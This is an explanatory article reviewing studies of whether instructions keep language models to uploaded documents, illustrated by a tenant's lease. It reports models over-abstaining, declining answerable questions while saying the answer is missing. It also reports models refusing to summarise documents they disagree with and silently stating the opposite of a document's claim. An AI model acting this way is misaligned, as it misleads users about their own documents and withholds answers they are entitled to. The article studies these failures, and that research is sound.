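# Can ordinary users reliably keep a language model to claims grounded in their documents?

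## What does it mean to keep a model to your documents?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies sell access to these models as chat assistants, many of which accept files such as contracts, meeting minutes or medical letters. People who upload a file often tell the model to use nothing else, or to admit it when the answer is not there. It is an open question whether this instruction changes what the model writes, and whether the user could tell if it did not.

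Suppose a tenant in England signed a tenancy agreement in 2025. She uploads it and asks when the tenancy ends, how much notice she has to give, whether she may keep a cat, and who pays if the boiler breaks. She adds, "Answer only from my agreement." The agreement sets an end date of 1 August 2026 and a notice period of one month, and it bans pets. It has no clause about the boiler.

### Two sources for one answer

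The model can draw on the text it is given, which includes her question, the agreement and anything else the product adds. It can also draw on *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes this as the information stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A sentence doesn't show which source it came from, so "You must give one month's notice" reads the same whether the model took it from her agreement or from the thousands of other leases in its training data. Test designers therefore separate the two. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of tests for factual accuracy, has one test for answers from internal knowledge and another for answers from a given document.

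A model can take in a short agreement all at once. When a collection is too large for that, many products use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system finds passages in the documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, an OpenAI help page for a business version of its assistant, gives a limit of 110,000 tokens (word-pieces) of uploaded text and says the details may change. If a single file is longer, the model gets the beginning directly and the rest only through search.

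"Only my documents" can in practice mean "only the passages that the search brought up". Thakur and colleagues tested the search on their own collection, a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. It returned the passage they were looking for in 91% of 700 questions that the collection could answer. For the other 9%, a model that kept strictly to what it received might have had to decline and wrongly tell the user that the collection didn't contain the answer.

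Many products place a *system prompt* before the tenant's message. She never sees this text, in which the product's maker sets the model's role, tone and limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked messages from OpenAI first, then those from the developer who built the product, then those from the user. Quoted text and tool output had no authority. (In everyday usage, "system prompt" covers both OpenAI's and the developer's messages.) OpenAI has since replaced that version, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new one keeps a chain of command, with users directing the model within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

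Suppose a letting agency runs the assistant, and its system prompt tells the model to add general advice for renters to every answer. Under that ranking, the agency's instruction takes priority over the tenant's, and she cannot see why the model didn't follow hers. Even when no other instruction conflicts with hers, the ranking only describes how the model is meant to behave. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of the document that its production models did not yet fully match it.

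OpenAI's help page on uploads includes sample instructions for a custom assistant. One line, "Only provide information provided in the document", is a *context-only instruction*. The next is an *abstention instruction*, under which the model should reply "No information found" when the document lacks the answer. People often write only one of these instructions and assume they have written both.

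### Grounded and true

A *grounded claim* is one that the supplied documents state or entail, whether or not it is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test that anyone can apply. The test is to put "According to this source" in front of the claim and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree. They deliberately did not judge whether the claim was factual, and they left the quality of the source to other measures.

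Under that definition, a document can entail a claim without stating it. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. The claim that he was 25 at the time passes the test, although the paragraph never gives his age. In a harder example, a text lists the running times of three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. *RankJudge* (2026) is a benchmark that has one model check another's claims against a reference text. Its grading rules accept paraphrase and reasonable inference but reject invented details and anything that goes beyond the text.

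Nobody can literally keep a model to a document, because the model needs outside knowledge to read it. With a context-only instruction, a user can at most ask the model to use that knowledge to understand the text and add no facts of its own. Graders use their judgment in borderline cases.

The tenant's agreement shows that a grounded claim can be false and a true claim ungrounded. "Your tenancy ends on 1 August 2026" passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues but is false. The British government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* explains that most private tenancies in England became rolling on 1 May 2026 and that an end date in an existing agreement no longer applies. "You usually have to give two months' notice" is true under the new law but ungrounded, because the notice period in her agreement is one month.

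*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Truth lies outside the model, and in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify it, whereas checking support takes only the answer and the evidence. This is the best reason for an ordinary user to care about groundedness. The tenant cannot audit the model's training, but she can check its answer against her agreement.

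### Four situations

What counts as a good answer depends on how the documents relate to the question. The question about the cat is the easiest case because the agreement contains the answer, so the model only has to find the clause and report it. It can still go wrong by declining to answer a question that the document answers, which is called *over-abstention*, or by adding advice that no clause supports to a grounded answer.

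The boiler question is different because the agreement doesn't contain the answer. The right response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer because support is missing, not because the request is harmful. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) describes how models often speculate or fall back on internal knowledge instead.

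Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armour points copper horse armour provides in *Minecraft*. The answer is 4, but the wiki documented the item only after the cut-off date of their collection. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any passages, said 8. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last reply a premise denial and do not count it as abstention. Their benchmark lets models use parametric knowledge as well as the passages, so it does not test a context-only instruction, but a model given that instruction could easily make the same error. It might tell a tenant, "Your agreement has no clause about the boiler, so your landlord need not repair it", which sounds like careful reading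 although the agreement does not support the conclusion.

In the next situation, the document contradicts what the model learned in training, and the document is right. Suppose the tenant also uploads a signed letter in which her landlord accepts three weeks' notice. *Private tenancy agreements*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, confirms that a shorter notice period is valid if the landlord agrees to it in writing. A model trained on the general rule may still answer "two months". It may also replace three weeks with "two months" when summarising the letter. This is a *silent override*, in which the model changes a document's content without telling the reader. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that, in such conflicts, models relied more on parametric knowledge as the text they were given grew longer.

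Finally, the document itself may be wrong, like the end date in the agreement. This is not rare in leases. Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021), in *Leases as Forms*, examined about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases and found them highly likely to contain unenforceable terms. In a smaller study by the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin, 51 of 70 Massachusetts leases (73%) had at least one unenforceable clause, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

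A model that obeys the tenant perfectly will repeat such a clause unchanged. Shelter gives the example of a tenant whose fixed term ends on 1 August 2026 and who wants to leave that day. He has to give notice by 1 June. Someone who relied on a faithful reading of the old agreement would miss that date and, unless the landlord agreed to less notice, go on owing rent.

The landlord's letter and the outdated end date can look the same to a model. In both cases, the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, and nothing in the text shows whether the text or the model is right. A wrong document doesn't always create a conflict, though. If the model's training ended before the new law, the outdated end date would match what it learned.

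### What "reliably" requires

The tenant can rely on her instruction only if she has said what she means, and it isn't clear that she has. She typed "only from my agreement", but she wants to know when she must move out, and her instruction excludes the one fact that matters for that question. A mismatch between what a person wants and what they ask for is a *specification error*, and people made such errors long before language models existed.

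The model then has to comply consistently. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a grounded answer one time and an ungrounded one the next. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographical questions, criticizes existing evaluations for relying on a single answer per question, when adherence to the supplied text can vary from sample to sample. Small failure rates also add up. If a model keeps to the lease 19 times out of 20, and its slips are independent, a tenant who asks twenty questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from outside it. The model also has to comply however the instruction is worded, since few people would guess that "use only my lease" and "base your answer on my lease" might have different effects.

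She also has to be able to notice a breach. OpenAI's sample instructions require the model to give the section number and exact text behind every answer, so she can look them up. This helps much less when the model replies "No information found", because she can check that only by reading the whole document, which is what she was trying to avoid. Automatic graders also have trouble with absence. The rules in *RankJudge* leave out claims that something is absent, unless the reference text directly contradicts them, on the grounds that absence can't be verified claim by claim.

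### Counting the gain and the price

Two measures describe an instruction's effect. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. What counts as wrong depends on the purpose. For a context-only instruction, it is natural to count an answer as wrong when the documents do not support it.

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions about a set of documents, which contain the answers to 80 of them. Suppose also that whenever the model answers one of those 80, its answer is grounded.

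| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 80 answerable questions | 78 | 60 |
| Answers to the 20 unanswerable questions | 14 | 1 |
| Coverage | 92% | 61% |
| Risk (unsupported answers among those given) | 14 of 92, or 15% | 1 of 61, or 2% |
| Over-abstention (answerable questions declined) | 2 of 80, or 3% | 20 of 80, or 25% |

The instruction removes 13 unsupported answers, but also 18 useful ones. If declining to answer does no harm in itself, the instruction is worth using when an unsupported answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a useful answer does good. That seems easily true for a question about eviction, but it may not be for a quiz night.

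The example also shows why one number is not enough, since a model can lower its count of bad answers just by answering less. Had this one dropped 31 of its 92 answers at random, about 9 unsupported answers would have remained among 61, and the risk would still be 15%. The risk instead fell to 2%, which shows that the instruction made the model decline the right questions more often than chance would. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first looks far better on wrong answers per question asked (0.05% against 8%), and the second on right answers per question asked (72% against about 5%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to decline. A fair comparison holds coverage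 equal, which is easiest when a confidence threshold outside the model determines which questions get answered.

In the table, the model with the instruction declines 39 questions, including 20 whose answers are in the documents. A user who believes the model when it responds "not in your documents" would be wrong about half the time. Real models do this too. When Thakur and colleagues tried a context-only prompt from another benchmark on their *Minecraft* questions, the models declined many that were answerable.

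The number of useful answers lost for each unsupported answer prevented also depends on what people ask. If the model behaved as it does in the example but the documents answered 95 of the 100 questions instead of 80, the instruction would prevent about 3 unsupported answers and lose about 21 useful ones, nearly seven for each error avoided. A tenant who asks only about clauses she half remembers is close to that case, while one who asks whatever comes to mind, including questions about the boiler, is closer to the case in the table.

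## Does telling a model to abstain work when the answer is missing?

The tenant's agreement has no clause about the boiler, and she wants the model to tell her so. To test whether an instruction to abstain achieves this, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without it. They also have to include questions that the documents do answer, to see whether the model abstains when it shouldn't. And they have to know for certain which answers are missing, which is hard because a model may have learned in training what the documents leave out.

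### Building questions that nothing can answer

Thakur and colleagues solved this problem with a cut-off date. They let the models search a 2,642-page snapshot of the *Minecraft* wiki from 31 March 2025, then took facts from 170 pages that editors created after that date. The snapshot does not contain these facts, and a model whose training ended before the new items appeared cannot supply them from memory.

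The answerable and unanswerable questions came from the same procedure. A language model read three random passages from the old wiki and wrote a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A search then found related passages, in the old wiki for an answerable question and in the new pages for an unanswerable one. The model picked a fact from one of these passages and added a question about it to the scene. A different model checked each question against the old wiki, and the researchers read all the unanswerable ones and replaced 21 that made no sense in the game. The final set had 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

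Without a shared procedure for both groups of questions, models might have spotted the unanswerable ones by their style. To check for this, Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their wording. With the names of game items removed, it scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also asked the models the unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with about 20% right, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It had probably guessed from the game's general rules, and no other model did well enough to suggest that it had seen the new pages.

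The scenes make the test harder because they lead the search to passages that look relevant. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that had inspired the scene but said nothing about the missing fact. Removing the scenes raised the average rate of correct abstention across ten models from 51% to 57%. People who ask about their own affairs also tend to describe their circumstances, so a test of bare questions would probably overstate how well models abstain.

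The standard prompt in these experiments gave models a sentence to use when neither the passages nor what they had learned in training was enough to answer the question. It did not tell them to use only the passages. With this prompt and five passages per question, models abstained on 56% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 13% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Adding a context-only instruction

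Thakur and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt from another benchmark, RefusalBench, instructing models to answer only from the supplied text. They ran it on 243 of the unanswerable questions and 299 of the answerable ones, giving the model only the top search result for each. They tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download), some in more than one setting.

Under this prompt, the models declined to answer 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined to answer 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the standard prompt.

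The unanswerable questions have no directly comparable figure under the standard prompt, but a separate run comes close. Eight open-weight models received one passage and the standard prompt, and said the answer was missing on 18% to 83% of the unanswerable questions. The scoring was stricter in that run, because a reply such as "that item does not exist" counted as a failure. But most models gave such replies too rarely to explain the whole difference, so the context-only instruction probably did make models decline many more of the unanswerable questions.

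The share of answerable questions that models declined makes the instruction look worse than it is, because "answerable" here means that the answer was somewhere in the wiki. The model received only one passage, which was the question's source in 46% of cases. In most of the others, it could obey the instruction only by declining. A model that answered whenever it had the source passage, and only then, would have declined 54% of the answerable questions, which is near the middle of the observed range.

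Given the same one-sentence instruction, the strictest model declined far too many questions and the most lenient probably declined too few. Out of every 100 answerable questions, the strictest model answered 22, although it had the source passage for about 46. It must therefore have declined at least 24 questions despite having the source, more than half of those it could have answered. The most lenient model answered 67 out of 100, at least 21 of them without the source passage. Another passage may sometimes have contained the answer, but otherwise the model was guessing or using what it had learned in training, which the instruction ruled out.

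Much of the loss came from the search. When it returned five passages instead of one, they included the source for 91% of the benchmark's answerable questions, so a model following the instruction would have had far less reason to decline. A user who sees only "not in the provided text" can't tell whether the model or the search failed.

### Asking for abstention in general

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested an abstention instruction on a much wider range of questions. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, including many that a model should decline. Some concern documents, such as questions about scientific papers that the papers do not always answer. Others rest on false premises, have unknowable answers or depend on personal opinion. The researchers also created unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question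 in mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

They then added a system prompt that described when a model should not answer. Abstention went up, both in ordinary models and in models trained to reason at length before they reply. *Precision*, the share of abstentions that were warranted, did not fall significantly. This is good evidence for the instruction, because if it had made models decline at random, precision would have dropped towards the share of unanswerable questions in the test.

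Over-abstention can rise while precision stays the same. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Without an instruction to abstain, a model declines 50 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones. With the instruction, it declines 80 and 8. Precision is 91% both times, but the user now loses 8 useful answers instead of 5.

Kirichenko and colleagues also defined abstention broadly enough that a reply with caveats or a partial answer could count, but the tenant needs a plain statement that her agreement doesn't mention the boiler. They thought a prompt was unlikely to fix what they saw as an inability to reason about uncertainty. They found that the reasoning models' working often contained doubts even though the final answer was definite.

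*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for a written instruction that told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the picture or text did not support an answer, and not to guess. The researchers used this instruction as a comparison for a method they were developing, which changes a model's internal activity so that it abstains more. They tested the instruction on two small models, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B for questions about pictures and Qwen3.5-2B for questions about text.

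The table gives their results without and with the instruction. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of failures the instruction removed and the share of correct answers it also removed. If the instruction had made the model decline at random, those two shares would be about equal.

| Test | Failures to abstain on unanswerable questions | Correct answers to answerable questions | Failures removed | Correct answers lost |
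|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures: altered questions or images (UNK-VQA) | 67% → 6% | 38% → 6% | 91% | 84% |
| Pictures: correct option missing | 68% → 44% | 81% → 76% | 35% | 7% |
| Pictures: options don't fit the question | 35% → 13% | 79% → 74% | 63% | 6% |
| Pictures: question doesn't fit the picture | 22% → 3% | 76% → 63% | 87% | 17% |
| Text: mathematics problems | 29% → 18% | 71% → 68% | 39% | 5% |
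| Text: facts spread over several passages (MuSiQue) | 17% → 9% | 48% → 36% | 46% | 25% |

On UNK-VQA, the instruction did little more than suppress answers, whether or not the question was answerable. Hasanov and colleagues thought the gains on the other picture tests also came more from "a broad shift towards caution" than from selective abstention. Their figures suggest more selectivity than that. When the answer options did not fit the question, for example, the instruction removed 63% of the failures and only 6% of the correct answers.

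MuSiQue is closest to what the tenant is doing, because its questions require the model to combine facts from supplied passages. On those questions, telling the model to abstain removed just under half of the failures but also a quarter of the correct answers. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, that means losing about 12 correct answers for every 8 failures avoided. The model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might do much better.

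### Declining when the evidence is there

When a test relies on search, it is hard to tell whether a model declined because it lacked the evidence or because it overlooked it. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LIT-RAGBench* by choosing the documents themselves. They wrote 54 questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each question came with at least eight documents, including the evidence needed to answer it. They then removed the supporting documents to make 54 unanswerable versions, and added six more with contradictory or incomplete evidence. They also translated the whole set into English.

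Every model received the same instruction to answer from the documents and say so if the evidence was missing, so the results show how differently models respond to the instruction but not what it adds. Averaged over both languages, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on 96% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declined 26% of the answerable ones. GPT-5 abstained correctly on 92% and wrongly declined 6.5%. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, with 72% and 21%.

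Over-abstention ranged from 3% to 26% across the 15 models, and it could also change with the language. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English, although the English questions were translations of the Japanese ones. With so few questions, one answer moves a score by almost two percentage points, so the test can't rank models with similar scores. But a jump from 8 to 20 is large enough to take seriously.

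Models often declined to answer when a long table had been cut into pieces and shuffled, even though all the pieces were there. Smaller models also declined when the documents used different words from the question or when the answer required an unstated step. For one question, the model had to work out a company's 2024 rank from documents that gave its 2025 rank and how far it had risen since 2024.

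An answer that the documents entail but don't state is still grounded, but a model told to keep to the text may fail to give it. Suppose a tenant asks for the last day on which she can give notice, and her agreement gives the end date and the notice period but not the day itself. An overcautious model could tell her that the agreement doesn't say, even though the day can be worked out from those two terms.

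### Declining because the option exists

Telling a model to abstain when the answer is missing also gives it an approved way not to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the effect of having that option by itself. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic puzzles, each with premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. Then they repeated the puzzles with "Unknown" as a third choice.

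The models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the puzzles, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Renaming the option "Indeterminate" made little difference, and even the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6 points. One model described its choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty."

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the puzzles that the models had declined. The models got 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model can solve a share *k* of these puzzles and guesses the rest, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them right, so a score of 66% makes *k* about 0.32. By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the puzzles they had declined, or 11% of all the puzzles. When the researchers asked the models to explain their abstentions, they nearly always replied that the puzzle was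 unanswerable, and almost never that it was too hard for them.

Ling and colleagues argue that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. The random words are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a person who had to choose between "true", "false" and "cerulean" would also work out what the third option was for. The models also chose "Unknown" 85% of the time on other puzzles, whose premises really did not settle the conclusion, so they were not choosing it blindly. And if they could solve only a third of the answerable puzzles they declined, declining the rest was reasonable, even if they gave the wrong reason. Still, the extra option made them withhold answers they could have given.

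The experiment did not involve documents, so we can only infer how far this effect explains the other results. It cannot explain the UNK-VQA result, because "Unanswerable" was already one of the four options there. The model chose that option for only a third of the unanswerable questions without the instruction and for 94% with it, so the instruction made the difference. This fits another finding by Ling and colleagues, that adding an "Unknown" option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

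In the tests by Itai and colleagues, the option to abstain was always present and may have caused some of the over-abstention. In GPT-4.1 mini, it could account for at most 3%, since that was the total over-abstention rate. In the context-only test by Thakur and colleagues, many refusals have a simpler explanation, since the passage often did not contain the answer. The effect is harder to rule out for unanswerable questions, because a model that abstains merely because it has the option gets the same credit as one that noticed the answer was missing. The effect probably matters most in small models. In the Gemma family, Ling and colleagues found that training to follow instructions greatly increased unnecessary abstention in the two smallest models but hardly at all in the two largest.

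### More caution or better discrimination?

Instructions to abstain clearly change behaviour, but a model can decline more unanswerable questions without getting better at distinguishing them from answerable ones. It may just decline at a lower level of uncertainty. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that the model has some level of uncertainty about each question and declines when that level passes a cut-off. Uncertainty tends to be higher for unanswerable questions, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off makes the model decline more questions of both kinds. Better discrimination reduces the overlap between the groups.

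If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the groups is

*d′* = *z*(share of unanswerable questions declined) − *z*(share of answerable questions declined),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the model can't tell the groups apart.

One comparison by Thakur and colleagues allows this calculation. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with their standard prompt and again with a template written for a model trained to abstain, keeping the questions and the model's weights the same. Correct abstention rose from 36% to 76%, but the share of answerable questions that the model declined also rose, from about 2% (calculated from its accuracy scores) to 24%. That puts *d′* at about 1.6 with the standard prompt and 1.4 with the template, a difference that could be due to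 chance. There is therefore no sign that the template made the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

This result comes from one small model, and other evidence is mixed. Hasanov and colleagues also tried discarding answers to which the model had given a low probability. This did better than the instruction on both abstention and correct answers for the mathematics problems, but worse on both for the pictures with unsuitable answer options. An instruction may therefore sometimes do more than make a model abstain more readily, but not dependably.

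The choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. When Itai and colleagues gave every model the same instruction on their Japanese questions, *d′* works out at roughly 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.1 for GPT-5. Switching models may therefore be the better way to get fewer invented answers without losing many real ones.

A context-only instruction may work better than a general request for caution because the model only has to judge whether the answer is in the passage, which is a reading task. A model that may use everything it knows has to judge whether its own knowledge is enough. A fair test would ask each question with and without its supporting passage, and with and without the instruction. Itai and colleagues varied the evidence but not the instruction. Thakur and colleagues varied the instruction, but they sorted questions by whether the wiki contained the answer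 rather than whether the passage did, which is what mattered under that instruction.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The context-only test used open-weight models, and the newest commercial models in the other tests were lighter versions such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, so extrapolating to the strongest models is risky. Under their standard prompt, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's release date or size, although larger models answered more accurately. Ling and colleagues, however, found less unnecessary abstention in larger instruction-trained models. If both patterns continue, the newest models will withhold fewer useful answers under an abstention instruction, but they may be no better at detecting that an answer is missing.

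## Does the model obey when it disagrees with the documents?

Telling a model to abstain doesn't help when the documents contain an answer that contradicts what the model learned in training, as with the landlord's letter that accepts three weeks' notice instead of two months. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*.

### Changing one fact

To find out which source an answer came from, researchers change a fact in the document and ask the same question again. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific papers in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They edited the detail that settled each answer, such as a number or the direction of a result, updated every other mention that depended on it, and left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. A model that relies on the paper should change its answer.

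They also made versions that reworded the evidence, added irrelevant text, or deleted the evidence. These controls help show whether the model is responding to the changed fact or would respond to any edit.

A model that ignores the paper and happens to be right would change its answers least when the paper is edited. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained as an assistant, answered 49% of the questions correctly when given the original papers. In a fifth of those cases, it gave the same answer after the edit, although the paper now supported a different one. Xu and colleagues call this *evidence bypass*.

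### Clinging to memory or following the page

Two early studies seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept to the answer from their training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports both figures and attributes the difference to how coherent the passages are. After a swap, the surrounding details still fit the original name, while a passage written for the new answer has no such details.

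Jeripity Venkata then ran a test with 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. The "document" was one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. Given only that sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that answer 98% to 99% of the time.

In another version, each model first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. This time the results depended on how well known the fact was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 95% of the most obscure facts but only 71% of the best known. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 85% and 54%, while Gemini switched almost every time. A tenant who asks about notice periods in general before uploading her landlord's letter may therefore have more trouble getting the model to follow the letter than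 if she had uploaded it first.

On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document and no prior knowledge. All five followed the document essentially every time, even for famous facts. When they were told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same document in view, the share of answers that followed the document fell to between 6% and 71%. But the context-only instruction had little room to help, because most of the models had followed the document almost every time without any instruction. The main exception was Llama 4 Maverick, at about 85%.

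Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, set a harder test with whole passages. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently to reworded questions and rejected the alternative. Then they gave the model passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

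When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the model's beliefs. Another task required the model to understand the passage, explain its reasoning and choose among four answers, and explicitly told it to ignore its own beliefs. All six models did worse on this task when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2's score dropped the most, by about 31 percentage points from the agreeing passages to the absurd ones. Stronger wording changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

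These results conflict less than they seem to. In Jeripity Venkata's test, a model could obey by copying a name from one sentence, and Sun and colleagues found that conflict did the least harm when models only had to copy. Models seem to follow the instruction when they can copy the answer from the page, and to follow it less reliably when they have to interpret or reason. For example, answering "How much notice does the letter require?" is close to copying, but to answer "What is the last day I can give notice?" the model has to calculate a date using the letter's three weeks instead of the more familiar two months.

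Sun and colleagues also found that pasting the same passage several times helped models answer from it about as much as, and sometimes more than, adding a written explanation of why the passage differed from the answer they would give without it. But when two passages conflicted, the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared more often.

### The same document with a different claim

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of whether disagreement itself makes a model misreport a document. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document makes a claim that models accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other makes a claim that models reject, such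 as that infants should sleep on their stomachs.

The claims cover health and science misinformation, stereotypes about social groups, ordinary facts and mathematics. A control group covers disputed questions in politics, history and science, on which a model should have no firm belief. Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 models to summarise each document in one sentence. Some of these models were versions of the same model at different stages of training.

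A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate note that the claim might be wrong. It counted as unfaithful if it weakened "confirmed" to "claims", called the claim false, added a correction in the running text or treated the document as fiction. Refusing to summarise also counted as unfaithful, as did stating the opposite of the claim without any signal. The *faithfulness gap* is then

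gap = (share of agreeing documents reported faithfully) − (share of disagreeing documents reported faithfully).

A gap of zero means the model reports documents equally well whether or not it agrees with them. Both documents in a pair have the same length, tone and structure, so a large gap is hard to explain by poor reading.

Another language model sorted the summaries into these categories, and a judge can have the same bias as the model it judges. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was false, even though it matched the passage. In this case, the judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators about whether each of 100 summaries was faithful. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and came from one model.

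Every model reported documents it agreed with more faithfully than documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It faithfully reported 99% of the documents it agreed with and 67% of those it disagreed with. In 311 of the 940 pairs, it was faithful only to the claim it accepted, and in 7 pairs only to the claim it rejected. The gap was 20.5 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for DeepSeek-V3. In all five families of open-weight models, the larger finished model had a bigger gap than the smaller one. For example, Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

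The average gap varied widely by subject, from about 31 points for misinformation and stereotypes to 17 for ordinary facts and mathematics and roughly zero for disputed questions. A model apparently needs a firm belief before it departs from the text. The landlord's letter is probably a milder case than any of these, because a private concession on notice doesn't contradict a general truth the way "the Sun orbits the Earth" does.

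A model can have a large gap and still rarely override a document silently. When Claude disagreed with a document about misinformation or stereotypes, it refused to summarise 47% of the time and silently stated the opposite in only 1.3% of cases. Tulu-3 70B, an open-weight model, silently stated the opposite 47% of the time at one stage of its training. The gap counts both as failures, but a reversed claim, unlike a refusal, gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. By this standard, Claude's behaviour was much safer than its record gap suggests.

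Asking a model to reason first, which people often do to get more careful answers, made some of the larger models perform worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew to 40.7 points. The share of documents Claude summarized faithfully fell to 10% for those it disagreed with and 42% for those it agreed with, because it often treated the source as a parody, a thought experiment or a fabrication.

### Telling the model to be faithful

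Zahraei and colleagues then added an instruction much like one an ordinary user might write, telling the model to report only what the document stated, without adding its own knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim was true. Across fifteen models, the share of faithful reports on documents the model disagreed with rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points. The table shows six of the fifteen, with the last column calculated from the other two.

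| Model | Faithful without the instruction | Faithful with it | Change in number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | down 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | down 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | down 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | down 26% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | up 19% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | up 50% |

Only five of the fifteen models ended above 93%, and one of those had started there. Zahraei and colleagues count five models that the instruction made worse, but one of them did not change and another lost 0.3 points, or about three documents out of 940. The other three clearly got worse, and all have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

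They conclude that prompting does not solve the problem, which is fair if the goal is to close the gap in every model. Their detailed results on silent override are more encouraging. In runs without a system prompt, GPT-4o silently stated the opposite of 8.7% of the documents it disagreed with, and the instruction cut this to 0.6%. The same instruction did not help Tulu-3 8B, whose rate went from 17.2% to 17.7%. Even GPT-4o sometimes failed badly. When one document claimed that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, the model, told to report only what the document stated, wrote that researchers had found "no empirical evidence" for this.

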